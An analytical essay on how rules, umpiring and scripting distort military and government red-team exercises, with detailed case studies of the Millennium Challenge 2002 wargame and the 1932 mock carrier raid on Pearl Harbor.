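# Constrained Military and Government Red-Team Exercises and Their Misleading Results

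## What is a red-team exercise, and how can its rules shape its result?

In a red-team exercise, a government or a company has people on its own side play the enemy. These people, the red team, try to break into a building or a computer network, or to defeat a war plan, so that the organisation can learn where it is weak. The *red team exercise* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a simulated attack that reflects real-world conditions and gives a comprehensive assessment of an organisation's security. But the organisers of any simulated attack have to set rules, and some rules decide the result in advance.

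The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern wargame to Prussia in the 1820s. One of its historical cases shows the method at its best. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British force across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 transports were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and the Germans won before the British could help. British planners then reworked their mobilisation and cross-Channel plans.

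The American record since the 1930s is more mixed. Some tests found real weaknesses, while others reassured people who should have worried or alarmed people for reasons specific to the test. Developers of advanced AI now have a similar need to find out whether they could stop a foreign state from obtaining their models.

### Who takes part

The blue side is the defenders, or the force whose plans are being tested. According to NIST's definition of *blue team*, they must typically defend against attacks over a significant period, in a representative setting, under rules that a neutral group helps to set and monitor. This group is the control staff, also called the white cell or white team. Umpires are the control staff who rule on outcomes, and adjudication is the ruling, such as how many ships the attack sank or whether the guards would have died.

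Control staff do much more than referee. According to NIST's *White Team*, they help to write the rules of engagement and the measures of success, enforce the rules, score the teams, and make sure that the test does not disrupt the defenders' real work. The group that helps to decide how success is measured therefore also scores the teams, and it normally draws the lessons and releases the results.

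In British doctrine, a "red team" challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions, while the players who act as the enemy form a "red cell". In the American cases, the red team is whoever plays the attacker.

The events take several forms. In a wargame, players make decisions and a model or an umpire works out the consequences, but no real forces move. An exercise uses actual troops or staff. Nuclear facilities hold force-on-force exercises, which are mock armed attacks on a guarded site. Armed forces also run operational tests, in which the normal users of a weapon or system try it under conditions meant to resemble combat.

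### Three purposes

An organiser may want to train people, try out a concept such as a new kind of headquarters, or measure how often or how easily an attacker gets through a defence. Organisers can be tempted to do all three in one week because the troops are already there.

Exercises with different purposes need conflicting conditions. Instructors want guards to meet many situations in a day, and they will stop play to correct a mistake. People testing a concept need free play, in which each side chooses its own actions and either can win, because an event that can end only one way demonstrates the concept without testing it. Scripting, the opposite of free play, means fixing events or outcomes, in advance or during play, whatever the players do. Anyone measuring a defence needs the defenders in their ordinary state, without coaching, and has to let a bad result stand.

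In a 1966 manual for the US Naval War College, which the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, Francis McHugh advised organisers to choose one primary objective: to give commanders either experience of making decisions or information for decisions. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) are stricter. Their first rule in *Six Rules for Wargaming* is never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because the mixture has too many variables for anyone to analyse a single part properly. Both men had worked on Millennium Challenge 2002, an American event in which control staff returned a sunken fleet to play so that live exercises could continue.

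A rule against ever combining training with experiments is probably too strict, because one event can serve both training and the search for ideas, although measurement suffers. ALSSA, an American inter-service doctrine centre, published an account of a training exercise under US Army Japan that doubled as an experiment. The combination caused difficulties, but units practised their essential tasks and the experimenters met their objectives. Grossman (1995), writing for the RAND Corporation, found that experiments inside training rotations at the US Army's National Training Center could give useful qualitative insight into new doctrine or equipment. Their numerical results were much less useful, partly because one experimental rotation is a single trial.

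One way around the conflict is to pursue the purposes one at a time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs red-team tests of banks and other financial firms, testers first attack in secret. Attackers and defenders then replay the attack together, so the staff learn from it after the test is over.

### Where the rules come in

In a hypothetical example, a navy owns a fuel depot with a fence, forty guards and a computer network that runs the pumps. It brings in a red team to find out whether saboteurs could stop the flow of fuel.

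The most visible rules concern what the attackers may do, for how long and to which targets. At the depot, the red team may pick locks and send deceptive emails, but it must leave alone the outside firm that services the pumps, because the firm has not agreed to take part. Real saboteurs might well start there. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) call a scenario artificially constrained when it leaves out realistic options and the objectives of the game do not require the omission. The objectives matter because leaving out the firm would do no harm if the navy had asked only about its fence. The European Commission wants the active attack on a financial firm to last at least 12 weeks so that the testers can work through every stage, but plenty of attackers can wait longer.

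The Commission reasons that staff who are warned of a test are likely to be more alert than on a normal working day, which alters the outcome. Organisers have two main remedies. In a no-notice test, they do not tell the defenders when it will happen. In a covert test, the staff under attack do not know that the attacker is a tester; only a small group does. In *How Not to Red Team*, Zenko says such tests should be independent as well as unannounced. At the depot, the chief guard hears on Friday that the red team will come on Monday. He cancels all leave and doubles the patrols, and nobody gets over the fence, but a week later the patrols are back to normal.

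Somebody then has to decide what the attack achieved, since most of the damage is imaginary. The UK Ministry of Defence describes several ways to do this. Umpires may rely on their professional judgement (free adjudication), apply fixed rules and data (rigid), or apply the rules but keep the right to overrule them (semi-rigid). Players and umpires may also settle the matter by collective opinion. Judgement can go wrong when umpires let something happen without checking that anyone could really do it, which wargamers call a hand wave.

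Fixed rules can also distort a game's outcome. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay that Weuve and colleagues printed as an appendix, recalled a student wargame in which the commanders of the blue side's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the computer model gave blue tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. A programmer had written that part of the model before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived, and no later update had changed it. Rubel did not know whether anyone had based a real decision on such runs. His account is a recollection, but the mechanism is plausible because programmers reuse old code.

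The reverse could happen at the depot. The red team leaves a dummy charge on the main valve, and the umpire looks up the chance that a real charge of that size would break it. His table assumes an older, weaker explosive, so the chance it gives is too low. He rolls the dice and rules the valve intact.

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that umpires are not impartial controllers. He considers them the dominant players in games about novel problems, where there is little experience or data to go on. An umpire can also distort the play just by being overworked. In another of Rubel's cases, the control staff fell behind and did not remove destroyed red units from the electronic map that the blue commanders shared. The commanders noticed the mismatch and stopped trusting the map. An analyst might have concluded that officers distrust shared maps, when the cause was a backlog in the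 control room. Wargamers call this an artificiality, meaning a feature of the test that would be absent from a real attack and can change the result.

Control staff can also intervene during play, often because time is limited. Rubel observed that a military game, unlike a chess game, has to finish in a set number of days. The director therefore skips a stretch of time and the umpires assume whatever decisions the players would have made in it, which turns the game into a story told by the umpires. Senior people can also force changes. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes watching a senior officer and the sponsor's representative force changes to the design in the middle of a major game, over the game director's objections. Afterwards, nobody could relate the information from before the change to the information from after it.

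Some interventions help the attacker. In the European tests, the control team may give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, if the authority agrees, so they can move to the next stage.

Suppose the red team gets into the depot's network and shuts off the pumps on the first morning of a four-day exercise. Two hundred sailors are waiting to practise refuelling, so the control staff turn the pumps back on and tell the red team to leave them alone.

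What the navy learns from that morning depends on who writes the report and who may read it. The depot commander's own staff write it, and they state that the depot delivered fuel on all four days. That is true, but an admiral who reads it in the capital will draw the wrong conclusion, and so will a legislature that sees only the summary. Anderson and Dilegge compare analysis by a concept's own authors to students grading their own tests. Downes-Martin lists three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to repeat exactly. He warns that all three may apply to the senior people around an important wargame.

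### Why there are limits at all

Most of these rules have legitimate reasons. A red team that attacks a working system can break it, and the European Commission lists crashes, damage to critical systems and the loss or disclosure of data among the risks. A team testing a fuel depot should not start a real fire to show that one is possible. Testers must also act legally and ethically, while a hostile intelligence service can blackmail a guard or threaten his family.

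Many of the other constraints come from budgets and schedules. Players' time is expensive, so organisers keep games short. Exercises with live forces are harder to schedule, because ships and aircrews are available only on fixed dates. If the blue side loses on the first morning and the control staff let the result stand, hundreds of people may go home without the training they came for. Turning the pumps back on was sensible because it let the sailors continue training. The depot's staff made their mistake later, when they counted the next three days as evidence about the depot's security.

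A practical remedy is to record an exercise's limits in its report so that readers can allow for them. Rubel wanted umpires to keep track of the major assumptions behind their rulings, so that analysts could trace an outcome to its causes and, where necessary, decline to draw a conclusion. Downes-Martin wants the report to record who changed a game and what effect the change had.

### Two ways to be wrong

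The same limit on a red team can produce either false reassurance, a test result that makes a defence look stronger than it is, or a false alarm, a result that makes it look weaker. False reassurance is the more obvious risk, since limits hold the attacker back. But the old night-flying figure in Rubel's story produced a false alarm, at least for anyone who took the blue aircraft's poor results at face value.

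Suppose the red team has five days to reach the pump controls on the depot's network from outside. If the network has a weakness that takes about two months of study to find, the red team will run out of time and the depot will pass. This result is falsely reassuring, because a real enemy with two months to spare would get in.

Now suppose that the network is fairly easy to enter, but the depot checks every user account once a fortnight, which reliably exposes intruders. An enemy who wanted to stop the fuel on the day a war began would have to get in early and wait, and one of the checks would catch him. The red team doesn't need to wait. It gets in on Tuesday, reaches the pump controls on Thursday and wins before the next check is due. The same five-day rule has now produced a false alarm, because the depot fails the test even though its defence would have worked against the attack the navy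 feared.

A rule skews the result against the side that would have used what the rule removed. In the first version the attackers needed the extra weeks, and in the second the defenders did. Identifying that side requires knowing how the defence works and how a real attacker would proceed, as well as what the rules say. If every rule hampered only the attackers and the red team still got in, the rules cannot explain its success, though that doesn't settle how often a real attacker would succeed.

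## Did rule changes decide the outcome of the Millennium Challenge 2002 wargame?

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military experiment that ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and combined computer simulation with live troops. In its first days, the red team sank much of an American fleet in the simulation. Control staff restored most of the ships, then took over more and more of the red team's decisions, and the blue team won. US Joint Forces Command, which organised the experiment, acknowledged in its final report that its staff had scripted the ending.

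The rule changes decided who won. It is less clear whether faults in the simulation contributed to the red team's early success, and how much anyone could still learn after the exercise controllers had determined the outcome.

### How the command set it up

Congress ordered the event and required both live forces and simulation. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials, puts the cost at $250 million and the preparation time at two years. About 13,500 people took part at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites.

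At a Pentagon briefing in September, General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, described how the simulation worked (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). His technicians had linked 42 computer models that the services had built for their own use. The exercise combined real and simulated forces, so when a real ship moved in American waters, its counterpart moved in the simulated Persian Gulf.

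The command wanted to try out rapid decisive operations, a way of fighting that it hoped would settle a conflict in weeks instead of months. In effects-based operations, one of two supporting ideas, commanders choose military, diplomatic, economic and other measures for their effect on the enemy, so they have to predict how the enemy will react. The other, operational net assessment, was an intelligence process and database that treated the enemy as a system of connected parts and was meant to show what would follow if blue acted on one of them. The command was also trying out new ways of organising its staff, including a permanent team of 55 specialists who could form the core of a headquarters, a group that tied civilian agencies into the military staff, and software that let commanders and staffs talk and share information in real time. A staff can practise sharing information against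 any opponent, but testing whether it can predict an enemy requires an opponent that is free to choose its own actions.

The scenario was set in 2007. A rogue general controlled the south of a Gulf country that most people took for Iraq or Iran, and the blue team had to secure the shipping lanes and eliminate his chemical and biological weapons. Kernan chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to play the general. Van Riper led a red team of 90 against a blue staff of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell.

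Van Riper had led the red side before, in the same command's Unified Vision 2001 experiment. At a crucial moment in that game, Zenko writes, control told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. Control had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the experiment had supported effects-based operations. Van Riper objected, and he received a promise that the next year's event would be honest and would allow free play. Zenko's account of this episode seems to rest largely on Van Riper's memory, but Kernan repeated the promise in public on the eve of Millennium Challenge: "The OPFOR has the ability to win here." (OPFOR, short for opposing force, is the American military's name for the side that plays the enemy.)

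The planning papers left less room for a red victory. Van Riper quotes them in his report of 12 August 2002, which the National Security Archive publishes as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Under the command's analysis plan, the experiment would succeed if it led to "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept of rapid decisive operations, a list that did not include abandoning it.

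The two sides' equipment was also uneven. Red had to document every capability it asked for, while blue received weapons the Pentagon did not expect to field by 2007, such as an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, blue also fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He wrote that nobody should draw conclusions from blue's success at missile defence.

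Van Riper was a well-known sceptic of these concepts and, according to Zenko, set out to win to expose their weaknesses, so he was not a neutral witness. His report is still good evidence because he reproduces control's own messages and grades each limit by how far it would distort an assessment, calling several of them minor.

### The attack of 27 July

The American ships were already in the Gulf when play began. The controllers had skipped the 17 days before the start and did not let the red team lay mines or fire on ships during that period, because the blue team's staff could not have revised their main order in that time. Van Riper rated the effect of this limit as moderate.

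Blue then sent an ultimatum with eight demands, which expired on 27 July. Early that morning Van Riper saw a second group of amphibious ships come through the strait, and he decided to strike first. To leave blue few messages to intercept, he had couriers carry his most sensitive orders and control towers use flashing lights instead of radio to launch aircraft. About two-thirds of the strike aircraft had rehearsed over land on 26 July.

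In Zenko's account, red fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet, and the attack was over in five or ten minutes. Much of the story's appeal comes from the speedboats, but Van Riper's report lists small boats among the red assets that had "minimal effects". A reporter at the September briefing said Van Riper blamed most of the naval losses on cruise missiles, which fits the report better than the speedboat story does.

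Sources disagree on how many ships were sunk. Zenko and Jones, the latter in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, both report 19, including the aircraft carrier. OODA Loop's *A long post derived from Inside the Pentagon (subscription)*, a summary of a trade-press story, puts the whole fleet under attack at 16 ships, so the two figures cannot both be right.

Control officially ruled that the attack had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The other loss counts are all far higher. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage for Van Riper's comparison, and his list of losses included major warships and amphibious ships.

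According to Van Riper, control arrived at the figure of four by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". If he is right, control recorded a planning requirement as a battle result. Jones reports another reason, that an adjudicator thought such an attack would not have happened in a real war.

### How control took over the red side

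Van Riper's report makes it possible to date most of the interventions.

| Date in 2002 | What control did | Reason control gave, where the report has one |
|---|---|---|
| Start of play | Barred red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Blue had too few staff and simulation operators to work all night |
| 27 and 28 July | Refused red's requests to shoot down a chartered civil aircraft and a tanker aircraft | For the chartered aircraft: the computer handling blue's deployment could not stop or change its run |
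| 28 July | Rewrote the night rules, with no red movement at sea and no submarine attacks | |
| 29 July | Rewrote the night rules again, so that on land blue could start combat and red could not | |
| From 29 July | Sent operational orders to red's chief of staff instead of Van Riper | Blue had not yet "set conditions" for landing troops by force |
| 29 July | Had red's surviving air-defence units switch on their radars so that blue could strike them | The simulation had to match the live landings |
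| 29 July and 1 August | Refused red's requests to use chemical weapons | They did not suit the character of the red commander; later, the exercise's secrecy level was too low |
| 3 August | Gave blue's senior adviser control over where red's chemical weapons were | |
| 5 August | Scripted the surrender of two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the red commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue's sensors could not find him |

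Accounts of the night rules disagree. Zenko writes that both sides could move their forces at night but neither could attack. None of the three versions in Van Riper's report restricts the two sides so evenly, since the first limited only red and the last let blue start a fight on land. Jones overstates the limits on red when he writes that it could not initiate combat after the restart, because in the report that ban applied only at night. Van Riper thought the repeated changes did little harm in themselves. He objected much more to losing normal night operations, because this kept him from putting the concepts under realistic pressure.

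The orders of 29 July mattered most. From that day, control and blue's senior adviser set the main battlefield conditions. The simulation staff were told in one message that red's radars would transmit and "absorb expected BLUE strikes", and that if the strikes did not clear the way, the staff would switch off the air defences in the model overnight. In another message, control planned to open a corridor through red's coastal missiles and to adjust troop numbers to match the live exercise at the army's National Training Center. According to Zenko, control also forbade red to fire on blue's transport aircraft. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders. He stepped down as red's commander after six days but stayed on as an adviser.

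These orders cast doubt on some of the successes officers later claimed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component, credits stealth aircraft with breaking through the enemy's air defences. Some of that credit may be deserved, since control's messages of 29 July list several air-defence units as already destroyed. But control had ordered the remaining radars to transmit, so later hits on them are poor evidence that stealth was effective.

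There is similar doubt about whether operational net assessment worked. At a review on 1 August, the blue commander cited a planned special-forces raid on a terrorist group as evidence that it did. Van Riper writes that the information for the raid had come from a special-operations cell inside control, and that staff later worked backwards to connect it to the database. In September Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, told reporters that the net assessment had persuaded a commander with large conventional forces to go after a few individuals instead. This sounds like the same raid. If Van Riper is right about the source of the information, Cash was crediting the new method with something that control had given to blue.

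### The command's defence

Kernan and Cash answered their critics at the September briefing, and parts of their answer are strong. Kernan said that an exercise measures today's forces against known standards, while an experiment tests ideas for the future. The enemy in an experiment may think freely but must act within limits. Kernan thought Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest and had not known about many of the constraints on everyone else.

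Those constraints were real. The event had to fit into about 17 days. Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the military also needed them for operations after the September 2001 attacks, and he could use some of the ships only at certain times. Zenko says the 36-hour limit applied to the whole live landing by paratroopers and Marines. If control had left the fleet sunk, the command would have failed to hold the live event that Congress had ordered.

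General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the argument more simply. If you kill a man on the first day, he can sit idle for the next 13 days, or you can bring him back to life and get 13 more days of experiment out of him. (The remark is second-hand here: the blog essay *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* quotes it from a newspaper.)

Kernan defended the ban on chemical weapons on similar grounds. A real commander who found his landing area contaminated would wait or land somewhere else. Kernan could do neither, because the aircraft would soon be gone and American training areas offered few alternatives. He also pointed out that Van Riper knew exactly when certain events had to happen. A real enemy would probably lack that knowledge, so a chemical attack timed to the landing would have exploited the exercise's fixed timetable as much as any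 weakness in blue's plan.

This argument is better than the ones Van Riper heard at the time. Control told him that chemical weapons did not suit his character, but he replied in his report that the command's own staff had written the character as clearly willing to use them.

Kernan also defended control's decision to force the blue commander into a risky raid at short notice. He said that winning or losing was beside the point, because he wanted to see whether the commander could gather intelligence, make a decision and get his orders to everyone in time. This is a reasonable way to test a headquarters, since the staff does real work even in a simulated battle, but it cannot show whether the plan would have worked against an enemy who fought back.

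*Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002), a Defense Department story from 18 July, already called the exercise an "experiment", so the command did not invent that label afterward. Kernan nevertheless promised "free play" that month, and in September he told reporters he wished he had not used the phrase.

Kernan also insisted in September that his staff had not preconceived anything. The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's later *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the event the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far. But in a passage that Zenko quotes, the same report acknowledged that the exercise's controllers had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". Kernan's denial and the report can both be true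 if the scripting began during play. Van Riper's dates suggest that it did, because he thought the result was fixed by 31 July.

Nobody can say who would have won an unconstrained contest. According to Zenko, the command attributed blue's apparent victory mainly to its larger and better forces, and that may be right. When control scripted the surrender of the two islands, Van Riper saw three possible reasons why blue had needed the help, but did not choose among them. The organisers might have made red too strong, the net assessment might have failed to direct blue's strikes, or the models might have understated red's troop losses. Even with the script, red held the southern mainland at the end.

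### Was the red victory a false alarm?

The blue side also had grounds for complaint. Commercial traffic confined the live amphibious ships to fixed lanes off the American coast. Kernan said nobody had thought about the effect on the simulation, in which the fleet's position followed the live ships and put it within sight of the enemy's shore. The navy protested that it never fights that way and would normally stay over the horizon, at a distance where its defences can work.

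Those defences were also partly missing. The navy's model assumed a war on the open sea, and when the staff switched on the ships' self-defence systems, they began attacking simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the staff had to shut that part of the model off. Kernan could not say how many ships the missiles had sunk for this reason, but he thought the missing defences might have contributed. Zenko writes that the attack overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis radar system, but some missiles may have got through because the self-defence software was off.

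The linked models also contained a fault that kept one type of blue missile from shooting down missiles launched by red aircraft. To test how much this mattered, the retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his assessment. This favoured blue, since a working defence would probably have let some through. His total fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

That correction resolves only one objection, because the fleet was still close to shore with its self-defence systems off. Neither Kernan nor Van Riper describes a rerun that fixed both problems. The number of ships lost is therefore weak evidence about how a real fleet would have fared.

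The complaint about the ships' position is only partly valid. When a reporter asked Cash whether the event was also a test of fighting in crowded coastal waters, which the navy said it wanted to do, Cash did not think so. But blue's tasks included securing shipping lanes and landing troops, which would have brought its ships near the coast at some point. A real admiral, though, would have chosen when to approach and kept his defences on.

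Other artificial conditions favoured blue that day. Control had brought the fleet into the Gulf without opposition. Blue also destroyed 12 red ballistic missiles on 27 July, four of them with THAAD, an interceptor still in development in 2002. Nobody seems to have worked out the net effect of the artificial conditions, so the battle doesn't show whether a few missiles and speedboats could sink a carrier group.

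Blue's failure to see the attack coming is much better evidence. Cash, who could watch both sides and knew about the strike in advance, told reporters that operational net assessment was meant to let blue "see all, know all" and had obviously failed. The organisers had realised this before red fired anything. The position of the ships and the behaviour of the missile software cannot explain why blue's staff missed preparations that were visible in its own intelligence. Van Riper quotes a blue intelligence summary of 15 July that noted red aircraft training over water and linked the flights to a coordinated strike on a valuable American target. He also saw no blue reaction to the rehearsal on 26 July.

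Cash's partial explanation was that the organisers had made the staff use the new tools without changing the old planning routine around them. Bell himself sensed an attack, Cash said, apparently because he was talking to other commanders almost around the clock. Cash asked why nobody had acted in time but had no answer.

Blue was also slow to understand how red gave its orders. It kept attacking communications sites, expecting red to switch to telephones, which blue could intercept. Red relied on couriers and on officers who knew their commander's intentions, and Van Riper says the net assessment database contained this information all along. Control's staff made the same mistake when they worked out the effects of the strikes, until the red team briefed them. This account rests on Van Riper's word, but it fits what Cash said about the net assessment.

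### From a restart to a claim of success

Bringing the ships back was defensible. Jones quotes Zenko, otherwise a severe critic of the event, as saying that organisers with such a task will refloat a fleet if they have to. A restart need not erase a result, though popular accounts often compare the case with umpires who overruled results in 1932 and 1942. Control could have recorded the loss of the fleet, announced a new trial and kept the two results separate.

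This may partly have happened inside the command, since Cash said that his staff documented everything, including the missed warning. But the official ruling was still four ships. According to Van Riper, the models' results and control's rulings continued to differ for the rest of the event, including for air and land forces. An analyst who relied on the rulings would have assessed a different war from the one the models produced.

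The fighting after the restart is also weak evidence of whether blue had learned from the first attack. Zenko writes that Bell's staff applied what they had learned and fended off later attacks. But by then control was giving red many of its orders, so blue's later success may owe more to those orders than to anything blue had learned.

Scripting did less damage to findings about how the American staff worked, and the command's decisions about its concepts in September roughly reflected this difference. Kernan said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He said effects-based operations and operational net assessment, which depended on predicting an enemy, needed more work. That leaves the permanent headquarters team and the group that linked the military to civilian agencies. His best evidence for the headquarters team had little to do with the simulated war. The army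 headquarters that had trained for the event left for Afghanistan in June, and the team helped another one take its place in less than two weeks.

This is more modest than Zenko's account, in which officials told press conferences that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Kernan's September transcript does not match that account, but others did make the broader claim. The magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the event had "tested and validated" experimental concepts. Myers (2002), an analyst at Joint Forces Command, wrote more cautiously in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that the command thought the event successful enough to carry out some of its recommendations at once. That could be true of communications equipment or a new headquarters team, but the claim that the event validated rapid decisive operations as a whole has no basis, because the enemy's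 defeat was scripted.

Kernan himself went too far on one point. He said that effects-based operations were not ready, but predicted that they would become the country's way of fighting. The scripted part of the event could not support that prediction, and the intelligence that such operations depend on had performed badly in the unscripted part.

Van Riper's conclusion is too sweeping in the other direction. He wrote that the command could credibly present the event only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped develop some procedures. That view would discard the failed warning of 27 July, which was the most useful result his red team produced.

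People outside the command could check very little of this at the time. Kernan told reporters that he would not release Van Riper's report until he had briefed the defence secretary. The command's own final report became public roughly a decade later, and Jones notes that it described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013. Five agencies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released a partly declassified copy eleven years after his request (National Security Archive, 2024).

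## Did umpires dismiss the 1932 carrier raid on Pearl Harbor?

At dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932, aircraft from two American carriers made a mock attack on the airfields around Pearl Harbor. Japanese carriers attacked the base on a Sunday in December 1941, and writers have since presented the 1932 raid as a warning that the umpires dismissed.

The 1932 files support only part of that story. The umpires assigned the raiders higher losses than their admiral thought justified, and they seem to have credited him with less damage on the ground than he claimed. But nothing in his report suggests that anyone reversed a ruling under pressure, and he himself doubted that carriers should attack a defended coast.

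### The exercise

The raid was the first big action of Grand Joint Exercise No. 4, which the Army and Navy held around Hawaii from 6 to 12 February. *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, written by the Joint Board, a committee of senior officers from both services, set out the scenario. An enemy coalition called Black had captured Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, while the American fleet, called Blue, was busy in the Atlantic, and Blue had to retake it. The American side was therefore the attacker, and Oahu's real garrison played the foreign occupiers. If the exercise is seen as a test of Pearl Harbor's defences, Blue's carriers were the red team.

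The board wanted to train the two services to work together and to determine how effective an attack on Hawaii would be and whether the defences were adequate. Much of the effort went into the landing that followed the air raids. In War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, the analyst Shane Reilly writes that 640 men represented an invasion force of 40,000.

The defenders had much more warning than the garrison of 1941. Both sides knew that play would begin at 5 a.m. on 6 February, but only Blue's instructions gave its starting distance of more than 500 miles from Pearl Harbor. The board also told Black that a fleet carrying about 40,000 troops had left the West Coast on 1 February, probably bound for Oahu. The defenders still had to guess when and where the first attack would come. According to Time's *ARMY & NAVY*, they sent columns of men to patrol the coast in case of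 a surprise landing.

One artificial rule favoured the raid by making the carriers harder to find. The Navy kept squadrons of patrol seaplanes at Pearl Harbor that could have searched for an approaching fleet in a real war. The board ordered them to a secret location before the exercise began and then assigned them to the attackers.

### The raid of 7 February

Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded Blue's air force, which had the carriers Saratoga and Lexington and seven escort destroyers. His report of 27 February, *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (U.S. Fleet Aircraft, Battle Force, 1932), describes the raid almost minute by minute.

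The ships ran without lights through the night of 6 February towards the channel between Oahu and Molokai. At 2 a.m. Yarnell fixed his position from two shore lights and turned north-west, and before dawn he reached a launching point about 40 miles off the northern tip of Oahu. The wind was 35 knots and the sea was rough. The first aircraft took off at about 5:40. Yarnell gave the number of planes in the operation as 150 in his summary, but listed 139 in his table of losses.

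Fighters reached Wheeler Field, an Army airfield in the middle of the island, at 6:22, then crossed to Luke Field, on Ford Island in Pearl Harbor. Lexington's bombers attacked depots at Schofield Barracks, a large Army post. Scouting planes found more aircraft scattered around several small fields. All the planes returned, though a few were damaged in landing.

The defenders had prepared more than is usually reported. Many of the planes on Luke Field were dummies, and one fighter squadron machine-gunned eleven "bombers" that turned out to be decoys. Fifteen of Lexington's aircraft bombed an ammunition depot that the garrison had already emptied. Searchlights picked up one squadron as it crossed the coast at 6:00, and Army fighters attacked two scouting planes at about 7:15. Yarnell still called the simulated opposition slight.

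His carriers were in more danger than his pilots. The ships had to slow to between six and ten knots to launch and recover planes in the strong wind, and a Black submarine, S-42, got close enough to attack both carriers that morning.

### What the umpires ruled

American Heritage's *Early Warning*, the best-known account of how the umpires treated Yarnell, says the defenders persuaded them to rule that anti-aircraft fire had hit 45 of his planes. Yarnell's table lists 26 aircraft lost to enemy action of every kind. Spare planes made up for much of the loss, and he had 134 available the next morning. The figure of 45 is probably wrong, because Yarnell was complaining about the umpires and had no reason to understate his losses.

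Other popular claims conflict with the 1932 files more plainly. We Are The Mighty, a military-interest website, supplies one of those in the table.

| Claim | Who makes it | What the 1932 files show |
|---|---|---|
| The raid hit ships in the harbour, or "destroyed" every battleship | American Heritage; We Are The Mighty | Yarnell lists airfields, anti-aircraft guns and an Army post as targets, but no ships in harbour. All four battleship divisions belonged to the attackers |
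| The defenders argued that their battleships would have caught the carriers | American Heritage | Black had submarines, minelayers and other local craft, and the rules forbade it to add imaginary forces |
| No fighter rose to meet the raiders | American Heritage | Army fighters attacked two scouting planes |
| The defenders had still not found the fleet a day later | American Heritage, from a newspaper report | A submarine had attacked both carriers within three hours of the first take-off |

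Reilly makes a more careful case in War Room, writing that the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers and minimised the damage to installations ashore. The attackers' losses were heavy over the whole week, but less so in the Sunday raid. Yarnell sent a smaller attack on 9 February and lost ten more planes. On 10 February he attacked again, and the umpires ruled that he had lost 16 fighters in air combat and that a 2,000-pound bomb had put Saratoga's flight deck out of action. That evening the chief umpire reduced his strength to 52 aircraft, from 126 that morning. Yarnell does not fully explain the drop, but he had only one carrier left on which to land planes. The worst losses therefore came in his third attack, when the island was fully alert.

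The umpires sometimes ruled in Yarnell's favor. They assumed that Saratoga's planes had been in the air when a bomb struck the carrier, and allowed the survivors to fly to Lexington. After another attack on 11 February they put Saratoga's damage at 70 percent, but they never declared either carrier sunk.

The evidence on shore damage is indirect. Yarnell does not record what the umpires ruled about the airfields, only that his own estimates "differ radically" from many of their rulings. He thought the Sunday raid would have destroyed at least eight of the 15 bombers that his pilots found at two small fields. Three days later, 15 Black bombers flew out towards his carriers, and one of them presumably scored the hit on Saratoga. If Black had no other bombers, the umpires had taken none of the 15 out of play. So Reilly is probably right, although Black may have had more aircraft than Yarnell's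 pilots saw on Sunday.

The story that the umpires reversed their verdict has much less support. According to We Are The Mighty, the umpires first declared Yarnell the clear winner, then changed their minds after commanders at Pearl Harbor complained that Sunday morning was an improper time to attack. The article links to a website for Pearl Harbor visitors as its source. In *Fleet Problem Number 13*, RBM gives a different version, in which the defenders were the official victors and the Navy thought Asians incapable of precise low-level bombing. RBM also confuses the exercise with Fleet Problem XIII, a separate Navy event that year.

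Yarnell mentions no verdict, no reversal and no complaint about Sundays. He criticised the umpires openly, so he had good reason to report any reversal he knew about. One could still have happened later or without his knowledge. But the exercise had no obvious winner. Play continued for five days after the raid, and Reilly writes that the umpires ended it on the afternoon of 12 February, when Blue's troops were ashore and still shelling their objective.

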